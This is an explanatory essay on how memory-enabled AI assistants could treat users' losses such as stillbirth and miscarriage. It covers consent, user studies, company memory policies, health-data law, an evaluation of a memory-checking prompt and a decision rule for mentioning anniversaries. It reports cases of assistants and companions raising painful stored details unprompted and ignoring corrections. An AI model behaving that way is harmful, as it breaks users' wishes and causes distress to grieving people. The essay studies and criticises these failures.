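Suppose a woman asks an assistant in April how much sick leave she can take after a stillbirth. She lets it keep the fact, so that she won't have to type the words again if she needs to extend her leave. Over the next few months, she asks for other things:

- **Help preparing for a support group.** The assistant can use the stillbirth and mention it, because it is the subject of her request.
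- **An exercise plan.** The assistant should take a recent birth into account, but it can suggest a gentle start and a check with her doctor without saying why.
- **A shorter version of a budget report.** The assistant has no reason to use the stillbirth at all.

An assistant can't mention a stored fact without using it, or use it months later without having kept it. But permission to keep a fact doesn't include permission to use it, nor does permission to use it include permission to mention it. A woman who lets the assistant keep a record of her stillbirth has not agreed to see it in her exercise plan.

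A memory's relevance to a request doesn't by itself give an assistant permission to mention it. In an example from *HUSH-Bench* (2026), a user asks for ideas for a quiet outing alone, and memory systems retrieve entries about a bereavement, a family conflict and the mother's house. Four models then work personal history into otherwise plausible advice. The entries are related to the request, but the user has given no sign of wanting to hear about them.

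Some developers train software to predict which memories people would like an assistant to use. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes this kind of training but warns that a predicted preference is not consent to collect, retain or disclose personal information. Even a good prediction that most bereaved mothers would welcome a kind word can't show that a particular mother has agreed to receive one.

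Using a date without mentioning it can also go against someone's wishes. If the woman has asked the assistant to leave the stillbirth alone, she may resent a series of oddly gentle suggestions almost as much as a direct reference.

### How people judge reuse

Similarly, people who have told an assistant about a disability often want it to remember, but not to bring the subject up everywhere. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, September 2026) reports interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States who used assistants regularly or had cut back on using them.

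Seven of them welcomed memory because it saved them from explaining themselves again. But stored details also turned up where they didn't belong. One participant had told an assistant that caregivers prepared things in the morning. From then on, whenever it suggested a glass of water before bed, it added that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap. The participant gave up correcting it and now scrolls past the line. A bereaved mother would probably find it much harder to scroll past a line about her baby.

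Two participants said that a reminder was acceptable if it was relevant. One of them also wanted the assistant to explain which earlier remark it was drawing on, and why. That would work well if the remark was about a wheelchair, but if it was about a stillbirth, the explanation would itself mention the loss. It would be better to put the explanation behind a link that the user can choose to open, as long as the link's label doesn't name the loss.

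Participants also differed in whom they thought they were telling. Six found it easier to tell an assistant than a person, mostly because it would not judge them. Three thought mainly of the company that stores the data, and told the assistant less. A grieving person could be glad to talk to the assistant but unhappy that a company has a record of the conversation.

The study was small, many participants were experienced with technology, and none of the questions concerned grief. A disability may also affect many of a person's requests for the rest of their life, while a loss may have little relevance to most of them, so the case for mentioning a loss is probably weaker than the case for mentioning a disability.

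*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) examines conclusions that software could draw from people's chats. It gives the example of a request for help with a sick-leave email, which can reveal something about a person's health, job and relationship with their manager, even if the person states none of it. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated their comfort with 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories. The average rating was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

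Surprise made a large difference:

| How the inference felt | Inferences | Average comfort (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

One participant saw an inference about how she had persevered through caregiving and intensive coursework. She said it was "bringing back memories of those struggles" and made her uncomfortable because she hadn't expected to see it. Facebook users said similar things about unexpected photographs.

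Comfort also depended on who would use the inference, averaging 3.75 for the AI company, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside apps that could act on the inference. Someone who lets an assistant take a death into account has therefore not necessarily agreed to let it share that information with a florist.

These participants had volunteered to inspect what software could infer about them. They might have been less comfortable if the same inferences had appeared while they were writing a report. But the software chose half of the inferences because they were sensitive, which probably lowered the average comfort level.

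### Six ways to get consent

Companies can ask for permission at several points, from the day a user signs up to the moment an assistant is about to use a memory:

| Method | What the user decides | When | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| General terms | Whether to accept all the company's rules | At sign-up | The user agrees before the loss has happened |
| Single memory switch | Whether the assistant may remember anything | At any time | Protecting one fact means giving up all the others |
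| Opt-in for sensitive topics | Whether it may keep health details, beliefs and so on | In advance, or when a topic first comes up | The categories may not cover a death |
| Question at disclosure | Whether it may keep this fact | Just after the user has shared it | The user can't foresee every later use |
| Question before each use | Whether it may use this fact now | Each time | The question can be a painful reminder |
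| Standing instruction | How it should treat a subject from now on | Once, with changes later | The software may misclassify a conversation |

General terms are the weakest of these because people may misunderstand what they are agreeing to. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarizes a survey of 846 adults in China about using assistants for health consultations. Many worried about privacy but disclosed personal information anyway, partly because they believed, sometimes wrongly, that the assistant would keep it confidential. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues, however, saw using ChatGPT as deliberately trading some privacy for help with emails.

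A single switch is easy to understand, and some companies also let users turn memory off for one conversation. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that temporary chats work only if the user chooses one at the start. The woman in the example might open an ordinary chat about employment law and mention the stillbirth only in her fourth message.

Asking permission when someone discloses a loss would solve that problem, but it would interrupt a person who has just shared painful news. Taheri and colleagues discussed a control of this kind, attached to each message, with eight participants, and four rejected it. One said that nobody could specify in advance when a fact would be relevant. Asking before each use avoids the need to predict this, and one companion user whom Guo and colleagues interviewed wanted to be asked each time. But frequent questions would make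 ordinary conversation tiring.

Before testing standing instructions, Xu and colleagues collected 179 incidents from 146 people in the United States who had told an assistant something and later wanted it to forget. They sorted the information into 15 categories, and a stillbirth could fit at least four of them: health, intimate and reproductive matters, family, and adverse life events, which include deaths. The study can't show how common it is to want an assistant to forget something, because it recruited only people who had wanted that.

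The researchers then built Fence, which keeps any conversation that matches a user's chosen categories out of the assistant's memory. Fifteen people compared it with ordinary memory controls, using invented scenarios based on their own experiences. With the ordinary controls, only three found the memory settings by themselves, while seven asked the assistant to forget. Median trust was 4 with Fence, compared with 3 for the ordinary controls, and people understood better what Fence would save. Fence did not significantly reduce mental effort.

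Fence would still handle grief imperfectly. It deletes a protected conversation after 24 hours unless the user intervenes, so a widow who drafted a eulogy in one could lose it the next day. In a test of 1,300 messages, the model Fence used found only 81.7% of the matches with the 15 categories. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94.4%, but about a third of the matches it reported were wrong. The three researchers who labeled the messages agreed least often about adverse life events.

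Fence also controls only what the assistant keeps, not what it uses or mentions. The woman in the example might prefer an instruction that covers all three permissions: "Remember the stillbirth, use it for questions about my health or leave, and don't bring it up unless I do." This is the most precise of the six methods, but it requires her to know what she wants and put it into words while she is grieving. She might instead say only "no baby topics", which the assistant could follow without a record of the reason. Similarly, six of the disabled participants first described telling an assistant what they needed, not what condition they had.

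### When the question is the reminder

When the woman asks for an exercise plan, the assistant might reply, "Would you like me to take your stillbirth into account?" The question is polite, but in asking it the assistant mentions the stillbirth before she has given permission, and a colleague looking at her screen would see it too.

Guo and colleagues recommend a single question that is easy to decline and doesn't reveal the content of the memory. They describe this as their own design idea, not a tested finding. For the exercise plan, the assistant could write:

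"I can give you a general plan, or use personal details from earlier chats to adapt it. Which would you prefer?"

This wording leaves out the subject and the date, and offers her a useful answer either way. It also avoids sympathy, because a phrase like "I know this may be difficult" would reveal the subject. If she ignores the question, the assistant can give the general plan with the usual safety advice.

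Neutral wording isn't enough if the assistant asks the question only about losses. Anyone who knew the pattern could then infer a loss from the question alone. If *L* is the number of times the assistant asks because of a loss and *O* the number of times it asks for other reasons, then

P(loss | question) = *L* / (*L* + *O*).

If the assistant asks only once, because of a loss, the probability that a question was prompted by a loss is 100%. If it also asks nine times about matters such as money or work, the probability falls to 10%. The pregnancy app that left one advertising field blank only after a loss could reveal the loss in the same way. Asking more questions helps hide a loss, but it also interrupts the user more often.

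The woman herself may guess what the question refers to, even if the developer has worded it carefully. The assistant should ask only when the answer would make a real difference, and only in a conversation she has started. A permission question sent on the anniversary would be a proactive message about the loss, even if the question didn't mention the loss.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say

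OpenAI's statements leave it unclear whether ChatGPT would store the stillbirth. Elsewhere, OpenAI describes limits on storing health details, but its *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that sensitive information "can appear in Memory if you share it". Both statements can be true, since training ChatGPT not to save such details may reduce these memories without eliminating them. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 stored memories from 80 ChatGPT users, in which ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without being asked and 35% of users had health-related information in memory.

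The "Don't mention this again" option comes closest to separating the three permissions, because it limits mentions without deleting the original chat or file. Switching memory off doesn't end every use of past information. OpenAI says it may still use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, which could protect someone whose grief has become suicidal.

Anthropic has users opt in before Claude remembers sensitive topics. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced in August 2026 that Claude would not store subjects such as health, religious beliefs and gender identity by default. Memory itself is on by default for individual users and, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, covers "the people and places in your work and life". Neither page mentions death or grief. A stillbirth probably counts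 as health, but "User's father died in March" could be a sensitive topic or an everyday fact about a person in the user's life.

The first time Claude declines to save something sensitive, it shows a notice that lets the user turn on storage for such topics. Some people will see this notice just after describing a loss. If they opt in, Claude also notifies them whenever it saves something sensitive, so they can check what it has kept but may also see repeated reminders. A loss that Claude hasn't saved can still be in the chat history, which paying users can ask it to search.

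Google's main promise is about how its Gemini assistant uses personal data. The Personal Intelligence feature, launched in January 2026, lets Gemini draw on services such as Gmail and Google Photos, though these connections are off by default. Woodward (2026) says in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Gemini aims to avoid "proactive assumptions about sensitive data like your health", but will discuss such data if asked. A limit on storage would protect users less here, because an email from a hospital, for example, would already be in their inbox.

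Google also admits that Gemini may struggle with changes in relationships, such as divorces. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) adds that it won't always account for a death in the family, and might suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner. It can also miss corrections. In Google's example, a user says they don't usually eat steak, and Gemini suggests a steakhouse a week later. If it made the same error about a marriage, a divorced user could correct it and still get the dinner suggestion later.

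Users can turn Personal Intelligence off for one chat, but Google turns it back on by default in the next one. Someone who connected Gmail to find flight details may not have considered that the inbox also holds years of messages about a fertility clinic or a divorce.

### Health-data law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include health, sex life, religion and ethnic origin. To process such data, a company needs explicit consent for a specified purpose or another exception listed in the law. Inferred information can also count. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the name of a person's partner in a Lithuanian declaration of interests needed the same protection because it could indirectly reveal sexual orientation.

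In the United States, the main federal health-privacy law, HIPAA, applies to health providers, insurers and their contractors, so it usually doesn't cover what someone tells a consumer assistant. Some states have broader laws, such as Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, which protects information that identifies a person's past, present or future physical or mental health, including conclusions drawn from other data.

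The definitions in these laws suggest the following answers, though courts could decide particular cases differently:

| What a user tells an assistant | Special-category data under the GDPR? | Health data under Washington's law? |
|---|---|---|
| "I had a stillbirth in April" | Yes | Yes |
| "I see a counselor because of my grief" | Yes | Yes |
| "I was due in September, but there's no baby now" | Very likely | Very likely |
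| "My father died on 3 March" | Probably not, by itself | Probably not, by itself |
| "My divorce came through in June" | Usually not | No |

A date of death is still personal data under the GDPR when it relates to a living user, so the ordinary rules apply. It could become health data if software used it to infer that the user was depressed. People whose grief is equally painful can have very different legal protection, depending on whether their loss was medical.

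Under Washington's law, accepting broad terms of use also doesn't count as consent. Without consent, a company can collect health data only if this is necessary for something the person has requested, and the law treats retention as collection. An assistant needs to process the stillbirth to answer the question about sick leave, but it is much harder to argue that it needs to keep a record of the stillbirth for next year's conversations. People can sue over violations. Nevada has a similar law, but it covers only information that a company uses to identify someone's health status, and it doesn't let individuals sue.

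The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR left the definition of special-category data unchanged, Brandstätter (2025) reports in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*. The proposal did include a new exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that sensitive data could then remain in AI systems wherever removing it would take disproportionate effort. A company would find it difficult to claim disproportionate effort for a saved memory, which is a short text it can easily delete.

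The member states' draft of March 2026 dropped several other changes, including a new definition of personal data, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which supported the exception for AI training, criticized the member states for following the data protection authorities' advice to delete part of the package. As of that month, the proposal had not changed the law.

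These laws regulate keeping and using information much more than mentioning it to the person who supplied it. Tanya O'Carroll relied on the right to object to direct marketing in her case against Meta, but that right wouldn't cover a sympathetic message that advertises nothing. Xu and colleagues note that the GDPR requires companies to limit the data they hold and protect it by default, but doesn't specify how an assistant should turn conversations into lasting memories.

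### Other people's losses

When a user mentions someone else's loss, an assistant may record it as the user's own. One of the disabled participants did research for clients, and an assistant began to list the clients' organizations as places where the participant worked. Venkatachary gives the example of a user who buys heavy metal tickets for a brother and then receives concert suggestions. The same error could lead an assistant to record a stillbirth as a midwife's or a novelist's own. One person who tried Fence pointed out that it could flag a fictional character's trauma, which a writer would want the assistant to remember.

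The GDPR doesn't apply to the data of dead people, though member states can add their own rules. Denmark, for example, protects this data for ten years after death. Information about a dead person can still be sensitive for the living. If a woman tells an assistant that her mother died of an inherited disease, she also reveals something about her own health, and perhaps her brother's.

Consent is more complicated when a partner shares the loss. Suppose a man asks an assistant how to support his wife after the stillbirth of their baby. He is bereaved too, and he can agree to have the assistant remember the loss. But the details of the birth are his wife's medical information, and he can't give explicit consent on her behalf. The assistant could keep "User's baby was stillborn in April", which it needs to avoid hurting him, and leave out his wife's complications and treatment.

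The couple may also want different things. He might like the assistant to mention the baby on the due date, while she wants to get through the day without a reminder. If they have separate accounts, each can give their own instruction. But some people share an account. One participant in the disability study used a sibling's paid account, and Xu and colleagues list other people's access to an account among the risks of stored memories. On a shared account, the assistant should mention the loss unprompted only if both partners have agreed. This protects the wife from reading a message meant for her husband, and he can still ask about the baby whenever he wants.

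## What an assistant should do by default on a date of loss

Most people who tell an assistant about a loss will probably never say how it should treat the anniversary, so the developer's default determines whether the assistant mentions the loss, uses it silently or leaves it alone. The most detailed proposal so far is Reconsider, a procedure that Guo and colleagues based on interviews with users of AI companions. It covers all kinds of remembered information, and the interviews were not about bereavement, so applying it to dates of loss extends their work.

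### What companion users complained about

The team interviewed 14 people. The first six interviews helped the team choose memory as its subject. In the other eight, which lasted roughly 19 to 37 minutes, people described times when a companion had remembered something, forgotten it or brought it up unprompted.

Several complaints were about timing. One participant was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked "are you okay?" because they had been in a low mood two days earlier. In a role-play, a companion abandoned a life-or-death conflict to soothe a fear of thunder it had stored.

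Companions also reopened subjects that people considered closed. One kept bringing up the details of a painful experience, even though the user had repeatedly tried to move on. Others treated old information, such as a cold from weeks before, as current. A participant who didn't want a passing mood stored at all said that "if it has to be remembered, one week is enough". Grief usually lasts much longer than a cold, but what a grieving person wants to hear about it can change just as quickly.

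The same people were also annoyed when an assistant failed to use what they had told it. They liked it when the assistant followed up on something they had shared, such as by asking whether a batch of jasmine had dried yet. One participant praised a character who put the user's hand in his pocket, a familiar gesture between them, without pointing out that he had done it before.

### Five checks and four responses

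Reconsider is a long prompt that tells the model to put each stored memory through five checks before answering:

1. **Validity.** Whose information is it, how old is it, and is it still true?
2. **Permission.** Has the user allowed this use? If the user has said not to mention something again, the model can't hint at it either.
3. **Added value.** Would the answer be worse without the memory? A similar topic or mood is not enough.
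4. **Reason for mentioning it now.** Has the user asked about it, for example, or does it change what the assistant should recommend?
5. **Scope.** Does the memory support the conclusion? One bad night doesn't show that someone is an anxious person.

A strong result on one check can't make up for a failure on permission, validity or scope. The model then chooses whether to ignore each memory, use it silently, mention it, or ask first. It should ask only if the memory would probably help and permission is unclear.

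Suppose an assistant has stored the fact that a user had a miscarriage, and she asks for a pasta recipe on what would have been her due date. The assistant should ignore the memory because it adds nothing to the recipe, even though it is accurate and she may never have asked the assistant to avoid the subject. If she asks why she has felt low all week, the miscarriage could be part of the answer.

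All the memories stay in the model's input, including those it is supposed to ignore. Reconsider therefore relies on the model to follow instructions. A developer who wanted to guarantee that the model doesn't use forbidden memories would need separate software to remove them first.

### How well the procedure worked

Guo and colleagues wrote 80 short scenarios based on the eight interviews. Five models answered each one twice, once with brief instructions and once with Reconsider, which produced 400 pairs of answers. Two AI judges, GPT-6 Pro and Fable 5.1, picked the better answer in each pair or declared a tie. The judges were not told which model or instructions had produced each answer.

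The net margin is the number of wins minus losses, divided by all pairs. GPT-6 Pro gave Reconsider 146 wins, 85 losses and 169 ties, a margin of 15 percentage points. Fable 5.1 gave it 203 wins, 112 losses and 85 ties, a margin of 23 points. The results varied widely between models:

| Model that wrote the answers | Net margin, GPT-6 Pro as judge | Net margin, Fable 5.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +41.2 | +35.0 |
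| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +21.2 | +38.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | +17.5 | +17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −6.2 | +17.5 |

The improvement is clear for DeepSeek and Gemini. For Claude it could easily be zero, and for GPT the two judges reached opposite conclusions. When both judges picked a winner, they disagreed on about half of the GPT pairs and 28% of the others. One judge may have been biased for or against models from its own company, but the study can't show which.

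Much of the gain may also have come from the ordinary conversational advice in the Reconsider prompt. To test this, the researchers deleted only the memory instructions and compared the shortened prompt with the full one on DeepSeek and Claude. The full prompt won by 5.6 points with one judge and 7.5 with the other, too little in a sample of 160 pairs to show that the memory instructions helped.

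No human rated any of the answers, though the team plans to have companion users do so. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a reason not to rely on AI judges here. In that study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, and one answer in each pair drew on their memories. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of cases and the one without it in 41.9%. When the prompt pushed the model to personalize as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. Among pairs where people had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time, while two automatic evaluators chose it 67.2% and 81.1% of the time. If Reconsider's judges also favored answers with memory, this probably counted against a procedure that encourages restraint, but nobody has checked whether they did.

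In one scenario, a user who had spent two weeks worrying about an exam wrote that it had gone well and asked for a relaxing way to celebrate. With the brief instructions, DeepSeek told the user to put aside the sleepless nights and the fear of failing, which reminded the user of both. With Reconsider, it acknowledged the recent tension in general terms and suggested a meal, a film or a walk. Both judges preferred the second answer. Telling a user "try not to think about the miscarriage today" would likewise remind them of the loss.

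In the second scenario, the assistant held back too much with Reconsider. Worries about a delayed team project and a lease renewal had both disturbed the user's sleep before. The user now said they were sleeping badly and frustrated by "that thing", and asked what the cause might be. With the brief instructions, Grok named both worries and asked which one it was, but with Reconsider it said it couldn't guess and left the user to explain. Both judges preferred the first answer because the user had asked for help working out the problem and the second answer left out the information that would help.

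### A simple decision rule

The choice between speaking and staying silent can also be written as a short calculation. This one is an illustration, and nobody has tested it on grieving people. Let

- *p* be the chance that the user would welcome a mention of the loss,
- *b* the benefit if they do,
- *h* the harm if they don't, and
- *s* the cost of silence to someone who wanted a mention.

A mention has an expected value of *pb* − (1 − *p*)*h*. Silence has an expected value of −*ps*, because it costs nothing to someone who didn't want a mention. The assistant should therefore mention the loss only if

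*pb* − (1 − *p*)*h* > −*ps*.

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*b* + *s* + *h*) > *h*, or

*p* > *h* / (*b* + *s* + *h*).

If *b* = 1, *s* = 1 and *h* = 3, the threshold is 3/5, or 0.6. An assistant that thought a mention as likely to be welcome as not would stay silent. Other values move the threshold a long way:

| Situation | *b* | *s* | *h* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.60 |
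| An unwelcome mention would be only a small nuisance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Nobody else has acknowledged the loss | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.38 |
| The user would happily raise it herself | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Colleagues can see the screen | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.80 |

These numbers are invented, but it seems reasonable to set the harm higher than the benefit. In Sumida and colleagues' AI diary study, users tended to be less satisfied when the assistant raised a memory than when they raised one themselves, though the difference was not statistically significant.

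The rule is a special case of one that Horvitz set out in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* in the late 1990s. His example was LookOut, a program that read an incoming email, estimated whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and decided whether to open the calendar. He noted that an unwanted interruption is more disruptive when someone is concentrating on another task, so the program should be more certain before it interrupts. Developers still use the idea. *PRISM* (2026) describes an agent that offers help only if the chance that the user will accept it exceeds a threshold. That threshold depends on how likely the user is to need help and on how bad a false alarm or a missed opportunity would be.

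Horvitz also considered a third option, asking the user. Suppose a question has a benefit of 0.5 for someone who would welcome a mention and a harm of 1 for someone who wouldn't. With the starting values above, silence is best when *p* is below 0.4, asking is best between 0.4 and 0.8, and a direct mention is best above 0.8. If the question did as much harm as a mention, 3 instead of 1, asking would never be best. In this example, asking is worthwhile only if its harm is below 2.25, so a question that reveals the subject may be no better than a direct mention.

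The rule needs a safeguard, because a large enough benefit can justify almost anything. If a developer set *b* at 100, the threshold would fall to 0.03, and the assistant would mention a miscarriage to someone who had told it not to. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues for this reason that permission should limit which actions a system can consider, instead of being one factor among many. An assistant should apply the rule only after checking that the user hasn't told it not to mention the loss.

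Estimating *p* is also hard. If an assistant mentions the date, the user may say the mention was unwelcome, but if it stays silent, it doesn't find out whether she wanted one. Tang and colleagues call this problem selective feedback. Another AI model's estimate could be badly wrong. If the gap in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* carried over to grief, the model could estimate 0.67 when the true value was 0.45, crossing the threshold of 0.6. People's judgments vary too. When ten participants in that study judged the same pairs again three days later, they chose the same side 68% of the time. The researchers had told participants to leave out sensitive information, so opinions about mentioning a death could be more or less stable than that.

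Finally, the rule treats the decision as if it came only once. An assistant that stays silent can still bring up the date later in the conversation, when it may know more, but it can't take back a mention. This favors waiting, except perhaps in the last hours of a day the user wanted someone to notice.

### One miscarriage from March to September

Suppose a woman has a miscarriage on Monday 9 March, 13 weeks into a pregnancy that was due on 14 September. Two days later, she tells an assistant about the miscarriage and the due date, and asks it to write to her manager because she can't work that week.

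**The reply in March.** The assistant could write:

"I'm so sorry about your miscarriage. Here is a short message to your manager saying you're unwell. It doesn't give the reason, but I can add it if you'd like."

An assistant should begin with one sentence of sympathy. *Miscarriage communication in Australia* (Wong, Frayne and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with 12 women who had miscarried. The women wanted doctors to acknowledge the loss before giving any medical information, and one kept going over the fact that her doctor "just didn't say sorry once". The Miscarriage Association's *Supporting someone you know* (2023) advises that an acknowledgment doesn't need to be complicated or profound.

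A bad reply would be "At least it was early, and you can try again when you're ready." The leaflet warns against both parts of this reply because most people feel that such remarks make the loss seem less important.

The good reply says "miscarriage" because the woman did. *Supporting someone who has had a miscarriage*, by Tommy's, recommends using the person's own words, since many people speak of their baby and others prefer not to. A person's words can also change. One woman in the focus groups first wanted to say "baby", but preferred "pregnancy tissue" when she needed an operation, because she couldn't bear to hear that doctors would remove her baby. An assistant that had stored "baby" as her permanent preference would then have used the wrong word.

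The women also wanted someone to check on them, many after about two weeks. They were talking about healthcare, so the assistant shouldn't take this as a reason to send its own message later in March. It could offer to help her arrange a follow-up appointment while she is still in the conversation.

**One question about the future.** Once she has the message for her manager, the assistant could ask:

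"Would you like me to mention this in later conversations? I'll leave it for you to bring up unless you tell me otherwise."

She has just been talking about the miscarriage, so the question reveals nothing, and she can ignore it without consequences. Her answer determines only whether the assistant may mention the loss, since permissions to keep, use and mention a fact are separate. If she doesn't answer, the assistant should not ask again.

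A worse version would be "Shall I remind you on 14 September, so that we can honor your baby together?" It uses the word "baby" before she has, makes her think about September two days after the miscarriage, and makes saying no sound like refusing to honor anyone.

**An unrelated request in September.** She never answered the question. On the morning of 14 September, she asks how to total a column in a spreadsheet. The assistant should give her the formula and nothing else. "I know today may be difficult, so I'll keep this simple" would be a bad opening, even though it doesn't name the loss. She would know what it meant, and a colleague beside her might wonder why the day was difficult. She may also feel fine. Tommy's points out that not everyone finds the due date hard.

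Suppose she writes instead, "I'm having an awful day." If the assistant puts *p* at 0.7, asking is better than silence or a direct mention, given the invented values above. It could say, "I'm sorry. Do you want to tell me about it?" She can then talk about the due date or about something else, such as an argument with her boss.

If she then asks why she might be feeling so bad, the assistant would repeat Grok's mistake by still not mentioning the date. It could answer, "There could be several reasons. Today is also the due date you told me about in March. Do you think that's part of it?"

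A few days later, she asks for help planning a baby shower and doesn't say whose it is. A good answer would be "Of course. Who is it for, and how many people are coming?" Any host would expect these questions, and the first one prevents a serious mistake. An assistant that still assumed she was pregnant might congratulate her. One that gave the miscarriage too much weight might ask whether she was sure this was a good idea, as if she hadn't thought of that herself.

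She replies that it is for her sister. She may be both looking forward to the party and dreading it. In *A few words* by Tommy's, a parent says of other people's pregnancies that "we can be happy for you, and still be sad for us". The assistant could offer a choice useful to anyone: "I can plan the whole afternoon, or just the food and invitations if someone else is running the games." She can then avoid an hour of guessing babies' weights without explaining why.

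**When she raises the date herself.** If she writes "I would have been due today", the assistant no longer has to guess whether the subject is welcome. It could say:

"I'm so sorry. Would you like to talk about it, or would you rather do something else for a while?"

The Australian Department of Health's *Miscarriage Matters* suggests letting the person show whether they need space, company or a chance to talk. If an assistant has stored a due date, "I don't have any information about a due date" would be a poor reply, because the person would have to tell the story again. Reciting everything in memory, including the date of the miscarriage and the week of pregnancy, would be accurate but cold. If the person wants to mark the day, the assistant could help them write to a sister or a friend.

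Her message opens the subject for that conversation. It doesn't give the assistant permission to return to it in October.

Simulations of mental health crises, a different problem from dates of loss, suggest that an assistant's help is better timed when the user returns to the subject first. *Remembering Is Not Enough* describes 14,256 simulated conversation histories, most of which included a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. When the simulated user never returned to the crisis, 21% of the assistant's recommendations came too early for the person's stage of recovery, compared with 15% when the user did. Someone who brings up a painful subject also shows what kind of help they are ready for.

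The same simulations show that it can be dangerous for an assistant to stay silent too often. When a user had been through a crisis involving suicidal thoughts and didn't raise it again, 59% of the later sessions lacked support that clinicians expected, most often a follow-up or a plan for what to do next. A miscarriage is not in itself such a crisis, but Wong and colleagues cite research showing a significantly higher suicide rate in the year after a miscarriage than after a birth. If the woman says in September that she doesn't want to go on living, the assistant has to respond to the danger, whatever it has stored about not mentioning the loss.

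### Three possible defaults

The worked case mostly follows one default, silence unless the user invites a mention. Developers could also choose silent use, in which the assistant steers around painful suggestions without saying why, or opt-in remembrance, in which it marks the date for people who have asked it to. The three lead to different behavior in September:

| Default | She asks for a spreadsheet formula | She asks for ideas for a weekend away | She doesn't open the app on 14 September |
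|---|---|---|---|
| Silence unless invited | Gives the formula | Suggests whatever fits her request | Sends nothing |
| Silent use | Gives the formula | Leaves out a hotel that specializes in families with babies | Sends nothing |
| Opt-in remembrance | Gives the formula | Suggests whatever fits her request | Sends a note if she has asked for one |

**Silence unless invited** could add to the silence that already hurts some people after a loss. For *It's just one of those things people don't seem to talk about*, Bellhouse, Temple-Smith and Bilardi (2018) interviewed 15 Australian women about the support they received after a miscarriage. Most reported a lack of support from people around them, sometimes because friends and relatives avoided the subject. One woman felt that the loss "didn't really mean anything to anyone else". Tommy's says that it is usually better to say something than nothing,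 and quotes a woman whose sister texts her on what would have been each baby's birthday. Someone who gets no such message might badly want the day acknowledged but never think to ask an assistant to do it.

This is a serious objection, but the women were talking about people who knew them. A sister who says nothing all day may seem to have forgotten or to be avoiding the subject, but few people expect sympathy from an assistant when they ask for help with a spreadsheet formula. Almost all the women Bellhouse and colleagues interviewed had also heard insensitive remarks, often from people trying to point out a bright side. If friends and relatives so often say the wrong thing, an assistant with only two stored sentences about the loss could easily do so too.

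This default works best if the assistant has a record of the loss, so that it can respond properly when the user brings it up. An assistant that had stored nothing would also not mention the miscarriage when answering the user's spreadsheet question, but she might have to explain it again that evening.

**Silent use** spares people more pain, but the assistant is still using the information. Guo and colleagues argue that a system shouldn't treat a request not to raise a subject as permission to use it covertly. The person also can't correct a decision she can't see. If she wanted to take her sister's new baby on the weekend away, she would never know that the hotel the assistant left out might have been the best one.

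Developers can get some of the same protection without using the loss. Many of the worst suggestions, such as keeping September free for the baby, come from memories of the pregnancy, and an assistant that stops treating those memories as current has no reason to make such suggestions. The assistant should get her agreement before using the loss to remove options that fit her request, unless ignoring the loss could endanger her health.

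**Opt-in remembrance** serves people who want to remember on a chosen day, as some of the Facebook users did. In Tang and colleagues' terms, a reminder the user set in advance is not a proactive decision by the system, because the user has already chosen its time and purpose.

The main danger is that remembering becomes a duty. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) studied this problem in *Afterglow* while developing a phone app for people whose pets had died. They surveyed 57 people and held group discussions with 20 bereaved owners. They use the term "coercive retention" for the pressure people feel when staying away seems to harm the pet or diminish its memorial. They also cite Kim and Park's interviews with members of online pet-loss groups, which found that taking part could keep people grieving. Losing a pet differs from losing a pregnancy, and the study did not measure whether the app eased or prolonged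 grief. But a yearly message from an assistant could create similar pressure if it seemed to require an answer.

The wording can reduce that pressure. If the woman had asked in March for a note on the due date, the assistant could send, "You asked for a note today. There's no need to reply." Anyone who sees the message on her locked phone won't learn about the loss, and she can open the conversation if she wants more. "Don't let today pass without lighting a candle for your little one" would be much worse, because it gives her a task and implies that she might forget. The assistant should send the note once and let her request another for next year, since asking whether she wants one would itself be a reminder.

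Silence unless invited is the best of the three defaults, mainly because its mistakes are easier to repair. A woman who wants to talk about the date can bring it up at any time that day, but she can't unread an unwanted message. Developers can add the other two in limited forms, by retiring memories of the pregnancy for all users and sending a note to those who ask for one.

The case for silence is weaker for a companion than for an assistant used at work. Someone who set up a companion as a friend or partner may expect it to notice the day, which raises both *p* and *s*. But the people who complained about the karaoke question and the reopened painful memory were also companion users, so a developer can't assume that everyone who chooses a companion wants to hear about every loss. The companion would still learn more by asking her once in March than by going on the kind of app she had chosen.
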